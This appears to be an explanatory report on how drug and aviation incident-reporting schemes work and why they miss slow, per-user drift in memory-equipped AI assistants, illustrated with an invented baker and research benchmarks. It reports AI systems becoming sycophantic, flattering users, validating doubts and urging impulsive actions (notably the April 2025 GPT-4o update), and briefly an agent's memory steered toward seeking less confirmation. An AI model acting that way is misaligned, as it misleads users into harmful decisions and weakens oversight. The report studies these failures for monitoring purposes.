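# Spontaneous incident reporting and slow behavioural change in adaptive AI products

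## What a spontaneous report is, and why adaptive AI is a hard case

A spontaneous report is an unsolicited message from someone who noticed that a product may have caused or nearly caused harm. Drug regulators and aviation authorities run schemes to collect these reports, and analysts search them for hazards that testing missed. The MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a press release from the UK medicines regulator, traces the British drug scheme to 1964 and the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. The crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974 prompted the US aviation scheme. According to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a newsletter of that scheme, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach six weeks earlier, but there was no accepted way to spread their warning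 across the industry.

Companies, researchers and governments are now building similar channels for AI, but these are poorly suited to adaptive AI products. An adaptive AI product changes its behaviour towards a user based on that user's history, through memory, a profile or further training. The change can be slow and can differ between users, and the user may like it.

Ruth, an invented user, runs a bakery. In January she starts asking an assistant with memory about her plan to open a second shop, at a rate of about ten questions a week. In the first week, 40 per cent of the replies contain a real objection, such as that the rent is high or that the oven loan still has three years left. That share then falls by one percentage point a week, reaching 15 per cent in the twenty-sixth week. The assistant has become sycophantic, which means it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense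 of accuracy or good advice. In early July Ruth signs a ten-year lease that the bakery cannot afford.

Ruth probably reports nothing. The assistant's expected number of objections falls by a tenth of one reply each week, while chance moves the weekly count by one or two in either direction. She also enjoys the conversations more than she used to. Her brother notices around Easter that she no longer asks for his opinion, but he puts it down to overwork. Her accountant sees the lease in July and thinks it was a poor business decision, like several others on the books. The company released no update that would explain any of this. If somebody did file a report, they would most likely date it to the day she signed the lease, when the assistant was behaving almost exactly as it had the day before.

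### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine, and the current US statement of it is *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that sell drugs. An adverse event is any harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that someone suspects the product caused. For regulatory purposes, FDA treats any spontaneously reported event as an adverse reaction, even if the reporter hasn't stated a link. If we drop the word "medical" from FDA's definition, Ruth's lease is an adverse event once it starts to cost her money, but it becomes an adverse reaction only if someone connects it with the assistant.

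Whether a report is spontaneous depends on how it arrives. FDA classes a complaint as solicited if a company finds it through a clinical trial, a patient registry or a planned search of social media. A complaint that someone sends in after reading a news story is still spontaneous. A second-hand report comes from a relative, friend, clinician or colleague and describes someone else's experience. FDA uses "second-hand" more narrowly, for a reporter without first-hand knowledge of the event, and regards such reports as incomplete until somebody has followed them up.

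A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes one from a confidential reporting scheme on Scotland's railways, where a train slid one and a half coach lengths past a platform without causing damage or injury. Near misses are valuable because they are more frequent than accidents and people can discuss them more freely. It is hard to see what one would look like for Ruth. Perhaps in May she drafts an offer with the assistant's encouragement and the landlord lets the shop to someone else, but nobody would recognise that as a safety event.

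Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish a hazard, which is a condition of the system, from an incident, which is an event that did or could have caused harm. An assistant that has drifted towards agreeing with users is a hazard. The drift may persist for months before any incident occurs, and a scheme that accepts only incidents would not record it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that AI has no widely adopted system for near misses, whereas older high-risk industries treat them as a formal part of detection.

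Analysts use the remaining two terms. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation. An exposure denominator is the number of people using a product, or the amount of use, from which an analyst can calculate a rate.

### From a change to an action

Every scheme depends on the same chain:

1. The product, or its effect on someone, changes.
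2. Someone notices.
3. That person suspects the product.
4. That person, or someone they tell, sends a report.
5. Analysts see a pattern across reports.
6. Someone judges whether the product caused the harm.
7. A company or regulator acts on the judgement.

*What is a signal?*, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), describes the last three links for medicines. UMC screens the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects. Once its staff have a signal, they assess causality, and national regulators then decide whether to change a leaflet, issue a warning or withdraw the drug. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a shorter chain for AI of individual reports, aggregation and action. They also want the scheme's operator to tie particular findings to particular responses, such as returning to the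 previous model if reports show dangerous sycophancy.

The fractions of cases that get through the early links multiply. If half of the people a product harms notice the harm, a fifth of those suspect the product, and a tenth of those send a report, the database receives reports from one harmed person in a hundred. If only one in twenty notices, the figure falls to one in a thousand. Better software at the fifth link cannot recover cases lost earlier, such as Ruth's, which fails at the second link.

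Providers can find some incidents themselves by running automated filters over conversations and reviewing logs afterwards. But Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. They also argue that where effects are diffuse, providers may be unable to detect an incident at all and must rely on the people it affects to report it.

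### What the reports can establish

Even a reporting scheme that works at every step produces only hypotheses. UMC describes a signal as "essentially only a hypothesis" which, with supporting data and arguments, justifies further assessment. FDA uses its reports to look for patterns or clusters that might point to unknown risks. It warns that the reports in its public database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), are unverified, that some are duplicates, that the underlying illness or another drug may explain the event, and that the data cannot yield rates of occurrence. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a further disclaimer, which rules out using the data alone to evaluate changes in rates over time or to compare products. The limit on evaluating changes over time is a particular problem for slow drift.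 If complaints that an assistant is too agreeable double in a year, the cause could be worse behaviour, twice as many users or a widely read newspaper article.

Railway figures in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* show how counts can mislead. Between 1997 and 2000, US railroad employees on duty suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, while contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries. Contractors therefore had far fewer recorded injuries per death. They may have done more dangerous work, or they may have been more reluctant to report nonfatal injuries. The totals also don't show which group ran the greater risk, because they leave out how many people worked in each.

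Choosing a denominator for an AI product takes some thought. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) poses one question that a rate could answer: of the conversations each calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many does the AI system encourage or fail to discourage them? The matching incidents were mostly reports of actual self-harm, the lawsuits that followed, or composite accounts of how chatbots tend to respond, none of which gives a count of conversations. For drift, even conversations may be the wrong unit, since a user with six months of stored history has had a different exposure from someone who signed up yesterday.

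### What drug reporting takes for granted

FDA defines an individual case report as a description of an event in one patient "at a specific point of time". To qualify, a report needs an event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The patient and reporter criteria apply to AI without much trouble, but the event and product criteria rest on assumptions that don't hold for an adaptive product.

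Drug reporting assumes a fixed product under one name. Batches and manufacturers vary, but two people who report on the same tablet are reporting on nearly the same thing, so analysts can pool their reports. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under one model name. A version number on each report would solve that problem but not Ruth's, because her assistant and her neighbour's can run the same version and still differ in what they have stored about their users. A useful report would have to include the stored material, and Sidhu and colleagues doubt that the memory systems of current AI agents keep good enough records for an investigator.

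The second assumption is that a report describes an event that can be dated. FDA's reviewers look for a temporal association between the drug and the harm, which requires a time for each. FDA's examples of serious events include the development of dependency, which has no single day of onset, but a doctor can still date the first prescription and the diagnosis. Ruth can date her first conversation, but the product was giving sound advice when she started using it in January. The builders of AI incident databases have mostly kept this assumption. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew its cases from two databases that define an incident as a single event, in one of them a "sudden" event, and acknowledges that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear there. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes when an incident begins and ends, and whether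 recurrences count as one incident or many.

Drug reporting also relies on a reporter who can compare the patient's condition before and after taking the drug. A patient with a rash knows that their skin was clear last week. Ruth compares this week's replies with last week's, so her baseline shifts as the product changes. The harm may also weaken the judgement she would need to spot it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports and found that loss of insight was more common in second-hand ones, perhaps because people in a delusional episode are less able to recognise it, though bystanders may also report the more conspicuous cases. Ruth is not deluded, but her brother is better placed to notice that she has changed, and he has never read the conversations.

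On this last point, an AI product has one advantage over a drug because the conversations may survive. Anyone with a reason to check could easily compare Ruth's first forty replies with her last forty, and would expect to count about fifteen objections in the first set and about seven in the second.

### Per-user drift and shared change

Ruth's case is an example of per-user drift, a gradual change in how the product behaves towards one user that may not occur for others. A shared change, such as a model update, reaches all users at about the same time. Both can lead to the same sycophantic reply, but they produce different patterns of reports.

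The best-known shared change is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users in a small trial had liked the new model, and the company's other tests had generally looked good. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. All of this happened in under a week, without a formal reporting scheme. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI noticed the problem because it appeared to affect everyone, so enough people posted about it. They warn that a failure affecting only a small fraction of users might never be noticed this way.

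Timing alone greatly affects how easily analysts can detect a fault. Suppose a company receives 20 complaints about bad advice in an ordinary week, and a fault produces 100 more. If the fault is a shared change and the extra complaints arrive within a week, analysts see 120 instead of the usual 20. If it is per-user drift and the extra complaints are spread evenly over 50 weeks, analysts see 22 a week, which is well within normal variation.

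Shared changes that affect users unevenly fall somewhere between. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding tool in March and April 2026. On 4 March engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March they introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and on 16 April they added an instruction to be brief. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The last fix came on 20 April, nearly seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible, and its engineers could match what they found to dated changes in their own records. With per-user drift, they would have neither reproducible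 examples nor dated changes to work from. An engineer who typed Ruth's July question into a new account would get something like the answer the assistant would have given in January.

The two can also combine. A company might release a new memory feature to everyone on one day, after which each user's assistant drifts at its own pace. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Complaints about such a feature would be scattered when sorted by calendar date, but they might cluster when sorted by how long each person had been using the feature, if that had been recorded.

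## How an assistant's behaviour changes for one user

The language model behind an assistant is a very large set of numbers used to turn text into a reply. Training sets those numbers, and between updates they are the same for nearly everyone. An assistant can still treat two people differently because the software sends the model much more than the latest question. It also sends the conversation so far, notes about the user and instructions on how to use those notes. Engineers call all of this text the context.

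### What the company stores and when it changes

The simplest source of difference is a long conversation. With each new message, the software sends the earlier ones to the model again, so the ninetieth reply depends on the eighty-nine exchanges before it. A new chat starts without this context. If the transcript survives and the company still runs the same model, an investigator can recover any earlier state by cutting the transcript off at the right point.

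Memory carries information from one chat to the next. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design. The company stores a set of short statements about the user, for instance that she is vegetarian. When she asks a question, the software places these statements in front of it, and the model writes its reply from the combined text. Changing one statement can therefore change every later reply, even if the model and the question stay the same.

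OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of ChatGPT's memory. The older one keeps a list of separate saved memories. The newer one continually updates a broader summary, which can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process known as "dreaming" that picks out useful information from the chat history. Users can read and correct the summary, but it leaves things out, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Some users can look up earlier versions of their saved memories, but OpenAI describes no such history for the summary. In a post on the company's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user asks for a summary history and a way to pin exact memories so that the system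 cannot rewrite or merge them.

Anthropic announced a change to the memory of its assistant, Claude, on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude now saves individual topics while the user is chatting. The previous system, which some business customers still have, rewrites a summary every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can read, edit and export what the system has saved, but a reset is permanent. On business accounts, the audit log leaves out individual users' edits. An investigator who wanted to know in July what an assistant had stored about a user in March would probably need a copy exported in March. The investigator could generate a new summary from the old conversations if they survived, but it might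 not match the one the assistant was using in March.

Assistants that carry out tasks can pick up habits in the same way. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a session in which ordinary-looking requests, none of them responsible on its own, led an agent to record in its memory file a preference for acting first and asking for less confirmation.

A profile describes the user in more general terms. The user may write it, as with ChatGPT's custom instructions, or the company may compile it from a questionnaire. Such a profile changes only when someone edits it, so on its own it would cause one jump in behaviour on the day it came into use and no drift afterwards. An earlier profile is easy to recover if somebody kept a copy. Profiles and memory overlap, since a summary that software keeps rewriting is in effect a continually changing profile.

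Training on user feedback changes the model's weights. In OpenAI's description of reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be one of those signals. Companies normally pool many people's ratings and release the resulting model to everyone, so the change is shared. It is also the easiest kind of change to reverse, because the company can keep the old model and restore it.

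Ratings could teach a model to be sycophantic if people prefer agreement, but the evidence for that preference is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, people in one dataset favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

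The same team also trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. After 1,000 training steps, models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 per cent of tests when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness, and in 36.9 per cent when they stressed the opposite values. At step 10, the gap was only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it does.

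### What memory does to agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect of context using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation as context, and with a memory profile generated from that conversation. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

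| Model | Sycophantic responses with no context | Change with conversation (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Memory profiles greatly increased sycophancy in some models and made no significant difference to two. The Llama figures are the least reliable because the model produced gibberish with 38 per cent of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude. It is also unclear how much of the effect in the other models comes from memory itself, because Jain and colleagues delivered each profile with an instruction to personalise, which they suspect may matter more than the facts about the student.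 Some models became more agreeable even after reading random exchanges with no information about the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots because the companies' programming interfaces do not give outside researchers access to them.

In a separate test, the students rated short explanations of political topics by how well they matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversation did not bring its explanations closer to the student's views on average, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics accurately. The same model might therefore give slanted explanations to a user who often talks about politics, but not to one who mostly asks about statistics homework.

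*PersistBench* reported much worse results. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models stored memories, then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8 per cent of the 200 sycophancy samples, and even the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59 per cent. The median failure rate was 53 per cent on another 200 samples, which tested whether irrelevant memories leaked into the reply.

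The way the benchmark was built explains much of this. An automated search generated pairs of memories and questions and favoured those that most reliably made models fail, and people then checked the pairs for realism. A sample also counted as a failure if any of its three answers was sycophantic, so if each answer had an independent 72 per cent chance of failing, about 98 per cent of samples would fail. Pulipaka and colleagues think the sycophancy scenarios approximate the risk in deployed products, which is hard to reconcile with a search that favoured failures. Their comparison with memory switched off is more informative, and it showed substantially fewer failures. Strictly filtering memories by their similarity to the question also cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88 to 14 per cent, but it raised the failure rate from 20 to 97 per cent on questions where the model needed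 its memories.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions about 20 users. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Just over half of the questions test for repetitive answers, so the overall score is a poor guide to sycophancy, but the separate sycophancy scores mostly fell too. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false statements without memory, and between 38 and 44 with it. The researchers also measured attention, meaning how heavily a model draws on each part of its context. After adjusting for length, the models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems made this worse by returning entries even when nothing in storage was relevant.

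The most controlled of these experiments found a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to a particular invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models, preceded by various fixed pieces of text. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while another person's profile made little difference. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

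Adding more history sometimes reduced agreement. When 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated maths and science questions followed the profile, the increase over the baseline shrank to 2.42 points. When a conversation with the matching person followed the profile instead, the increase was 3.53 points. A memory system that keeps a short, current profile close to the question may therefore encourage agreement more than a very long chat does.

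SycoDrift shows each model a fixed context and takes one answer, so it does not measure drift, despite its name. None of the other benchmarks follows one person's assistant as its memory builds up. Together, the benchmarks make it likely that stored information about a user pushes many models towards agreement. Whether this effect grows from week to week depends on what the memory system adds, which none of them measured. Ruth's fall of 25 percentage points is larger than any increase in SycoDrift but within the range that Jain and colleagues found, although the measures differ.

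### Five days of personalised advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues studied how personalisation affects users. The 992 participants completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot about their relationships. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's received a growing summary of earlier conversations, and the third's received a fixed profile based on a questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand.

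Most of the changes over the five days occurred in every group. With each session, participants' ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14. They also became more willing to follow its advice. Neither form of personalisation made closeness, competence or usefulness rise faster, and Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure. However, the trial had no group that spent the week without a chatbot, so some of the rise could come from thinking about one's relationships for five days or from answering the same questions each evening.

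Personalisation did affect some outcomes. Participants in all groups disclosed more about themselves as the days went by, and disclosures rose fastest in the memory group. Yet this group did not describe its conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. The finding is exploratory, but if it holds, people can change how they behave towards an assistant without noticing, and so would not report it. The memory group also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a final task, but no more of its impossible ones.

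After the trial, people in the memory group and in the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In the questionnaire group, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. At Easter, Ruth's brother noticed that she had stopped asking for his opinion. The trial suggests that this can happen even with an assistant that stores nothing about its user, so his observation would be weak evidence that Ruth's assistant had drifted.

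Instructions may also matter apart from memories. At the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take advice than the group without personalisation, although the memory group's chatbot had no stored memories yet. The researchers think the difference may come from the instructions on how to personalise, which were the same for the memory and questionnaire groups' chatbots.

The five-day trial cannot show what happens over months. At the pace in Ruth's case, an assistant's objection rate would fall by less than one percentage point in five days. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed slower or smaller effects of personalisation. They also assigned the topics, personalised only through text in the prompt, and left the interaction between personalisation and sycophancy to future work. A company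 that trained a separate model on each user's data might get different results. Longer studies have so far addressed other questions. *Voice Agents* (November 2026), a research survey, describes one that followed fifteen older adults' voice commands at home for eighteen months, but it examined cognitive change and did not test the reliability of an assistant's memory.

### When the user changes too

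People learn how to talk to an assistant. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day trial of PAIR, a companion agent with memory across sessions. Participants used it about as often at the end as at the start, but the amount they typed per turn fell by an estimated 4.3 per cent a day, or about 44 per cent from the first day to the fourteenth. Their average rating of its helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

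A user who sends shorter or different messages gets different replies, even if nothing else has changed. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant ten questions a week. In January, eight are about whether to do something, such as take on the rent, and two are about how to do something, such as lay out the counter. The assistant objects to half of the "whether" questions and none of the "how" questions, so 40 per cent of its replies contain an objection. By July she has mostly decided, and only three of her ten questions are "whether" questions, so the share falls to 15 per cent. These are the figures from the start and end of her story, but in this version the assistant has behaved the same way throughout.

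A report that an assistant "has changed" can therefore describe a change in the product, in the user or in both. To tell these apart, an investigator who counts objections in the transcript would also need to sort the questions, or to have asked the assistant the same question at intervals. The two kinds of change may also reinforce each other. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical paper without data, proposes that as conversations become smoother, users lose the motivation to correct the system and come to see correction as optional.

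### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described its best-known sycophancy failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A longer post from 2 May gives the details.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

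The tests before release gave little warning. Users had liked the new model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old one. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy.

The one warning came from experienced staff who try out each model by hand. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

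OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce the change proactively, and its release notes gave too little detail about what was different. Users still noticed, and one complained in a post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model was calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the fault "a big story" in a 30 April blog post commenting on OpenAI's first post. Several journalists had already contacted him about it.

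Staff spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback. The full rollback started on Monday 28 April, four days after the first users received the update and three days after it had reached everyone.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let behavioural problems block a launch and to add a trial phase for volunteers. In its April post it also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, saying that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. This may well serve users better, but it also means that fewer of them share the same experience, which had helped to expose this fault.

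### Why drift in one account is harder to see

Ruth's baseline shifts along with her assistant, so she has no sharp contrast to notice. She also has no strangers with the same fault to compare screenshots with. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) adds that when an assistant stores a memory but fails to use it, the user never sees the answer that memory would have produced. The error is therefore invisible, and the gap between what the user expects and what the assistant does widens with continued use. The same is true of a memory that tilts advice towards agreement. Ruth sees one reply to her question about the lease, but not the reply the assistant would have written without six months of notes.

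The company's own measurements would help little. Suppose that for 1 per cent of users, the share of the assistant's replies that contain an objection falls from 40 to 15 per cent, while for everyone else it stays at 40. The average across all users falls to 39.75 per cent. If a few other assistants became more critical over the same period, the average might not move at all. An A/B test of two model versions could also miss the drift, because similar drift in both groups would cancel out. Ratings might even improve, as they seem to have done in the trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

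Reversing the change would also be harder. OpenAI had a previous model to restore, whereas Ruth may have no earlier copy of her assistant's memory. She could delete the memory and start again, but a permanent reset of the kind Anthropic offers would erase the notes that an investigator would most want to read.

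## How drug reports are collected: FAERS, its successor AEMS, and the Yellow Card

Carol, an invented patient of 61, lives in Ohio and starts a new injection for arthritis on 1 March 2026. On 20 March she goes into hospital with hepatitis (inflammation of the liver), which the drug's labelling does not mention. Her case suits a reporting scheme much better than Ruth's because Carol was well in February, she knows the date of her first injection, and a blood test confirms that something is wrong.

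### The minimum a report needs

Regulators require little detail for most of the four elements of a valid report: the patient, the reporter, the suspect product and the event. According to MHRA's *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction*, one detail about the patient is enough, such as sex or age. The reporter has to leave a name and address so that staff can ask questions later. YCC Scotland, the scheme's Scottish centre, warns that an anonymous report is unlikely to enter the database.

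Beyond the minimum, the MHRA would like to know the dose, the dates of treatment, when the reaction began, how it turned out and what other drugs the patient took in the previous three months. But it tells people not to delay a report if they lack some of these details. This policy brings in reports that would otherwise be lost, but it leaves gaps in the data. The US database has similar gaps. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) found that 38.5 per cent of the drug reports in the database lacked the patient's age and 12.4 per cent lacked their sex.

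### Two routes to the FDA

Carol's daughter fills in a form through MedWatch, the FDA's programme for voluntary reports from the public and clinicians. Her second-hand report goes straight to the agency. On 24 March a hospital doctor, who like her has no general legal duty to report, phones the manufacturer about the same case.

That call starts a legal deadline. The federal rule, published online as eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, gives a company 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, so it must report Carol's case by 8 April. An event is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, significant disability or a birth defect, or if doctors judge that it could lead to one of these without treatment. It is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer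 version. The company must report Carol's case even if it doubts that the drug was responsible, because the rule allows it to withhold a report for that reason only when the event comes from a study.

The company must also investigate. If Carol's test results arrive on 15 April, the company has until 30 April to pass them on. If the hospital refuses to release them, the company should keep a record of its attempts to get them. It must keep records of every adverse event, including raw data and letters, for ten years. FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturer fails to keep records or report. The rule also states that a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm, which makes reporting less risky for companies.

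Companies have longer to report events that are minor or already on the label. For the first three years after a drug's approval, they send these reports every quarter, within 30 days of the quarter's end. After that, they send them once a year, within 60 days of the anniversary of approval. A complaint that reaches the maker of an older drug just after the anniversary can therefore take about 14 months to reach FDA. If a drug gradually made Carol irritable but never put her in hospital, the company would probably report her case on this slower schedule.

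### What the mix of reports does to the data

The same case can now be in the system twice. Carol's daughter has described a woman who "turned yellow" in March, and the company has described a 61-year-old patient with hepatitis. Someone has to notice that the drug, the dates and the patient match, which is harder if the daughter left out the age. The company's case number links its follow-up reports to its first report, but the daughter doesn't have that number. According to TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), the UK regulator also receives reports directly and through companies. The MHRA can detect duplicates and link them, and it asks people with new information to report even if somebody else already has.

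It is also hard to tell who noticed the harm. Lakhan found that 48.8 per cent of US drug reports came from health professionals and 48 per cent from consumers. However, FDA's public dashboard counts manufacturers' reports under health professionals, so the first figure probably overstates how much clinicians report on their own initiative.

Mandatory reporting does not guarantee good reports. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes a study of US medical devices, whose makers also have to report harms. The researchers concluded that FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and late information, which led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. A company that reports on itself decides in practice how hard to look for harms, and it has little reason to look harder if the regulator accepts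 poor reports.

### Coding and reading

Before analysts can search the reports, a coder has to translate the events into standard terms. FDA uses the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) for these terms and an international format for the electronic record. The coder might turn the daughter's "turned yellow and slept all day" into jaundice and fatigue. An analyst can then find all the reports coded as jaundice with one search, whatever words people used.

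The codes leave out most of what happened, including the order and speed of events. They also work only for problems that somebody foresaw. One set of counts from openFDA, the agency's public data service, includes 15,295 uses of a code for device problems that have no appropriate term, compared with 11,850 for computer software problems. An analyst can count the reports in the first group but would have to read them to learn whether they have anything in common.

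FDA received more than two million drug reports in 2025, or about 5,700 a day, so its staff rely partly on statistical screening to decide where to look. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, staff enter potential signals in a tracking system, and the agency publishes a list of the new ones every quarter. After an evaluation, FDA may find no link with the drug, change the labelling, require a plan to manage the risk, suspend or withdraw the drug, or gather more data. Appearing on the list does not mean that a drug has the risk. If Carol's hepatitis contributes to a signal, it will probably be because FDA received similar reports about several other patients.

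### From FAERS to AEMS

Until March 2026, Carol's report would have gone into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the agency's database for drugs and biological medicines. On 11 March the FDA replaced FAERS with AEMS and moved the existing data into it. The agency had been handling about six million reports a year for all types of product in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run.

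| Older system | Products | Planned move to AEMS |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Drugs, biological medicines, cosmetics | At launch |
| VAERS | Vaccines | Displayed in AEMS from launch |
| AERS (two databases) | Animal drugs and animal foods | At launch |
| MAUDE | Medical devices | By the end of May 2026 |
| HFCS | Human foods and dietary supplements | By the end of May 2026 |
| CTPAE | E-cigarettes and other tobacco products | By the end of May 2026 |

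The word "replaced" in FDA's announcement is misleading for vaccines. FDA runs VAERS jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Association of Immunization Managers points out that the VAERS website, intake process and reporting requirements are unchanged. AEMS is another place to view VAERS reports.

On launch day, Lakhan counted 32,815,201 drug and biological reports in AEMS. About 55 per cent were serious but not fatal, and 8.8 per cent involved a death. The yearly total rose from 1,198,411 in 2014 to a peak of 2,359,318 in 2022. The figure for 2025 was 2,081,379, although late reports will probably raise it. After 2014, more people may have taken drugs, companies faced more reporting requirements, and electronic forms made reporting easier, so the increase does not show that drugs became more dangerous.

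FDA used to release drug reports every quarter. It began publishing them in real time under FAERS, as Naylor Network's *FDA Begins Real-Time Reporting of Adverse Event Data* shows, although it presents real-time publication as a major benefit of AEMS. FDA still issues raw data files every quarter, and posted the file for January to March 2026 on 28 April.

Faster publication helps outsiders spot a sudden cluster of reports. If a scheme like AEMS had covered ChatGPT in April 2025, researchers could have seen complaints about the sycophantic update within days. Faster publication would help much less with a harm that develops over six months, because most of the delay comes before anybody reports it.

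Publishing quickly also has drawbacks. The committee behind the 2004 review from TSO, the UK government's publisher, opposed real-time online access to Yellow Card data because it wanted the regulator to have time to act on a hazard and to remove personal details included by mistake. FDA now uses AI tools to help with redaction. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says it is unclear how anyone will check the claims in reports that appear so quickly. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized*, expects more questions from campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers, and more misreadings of the data.

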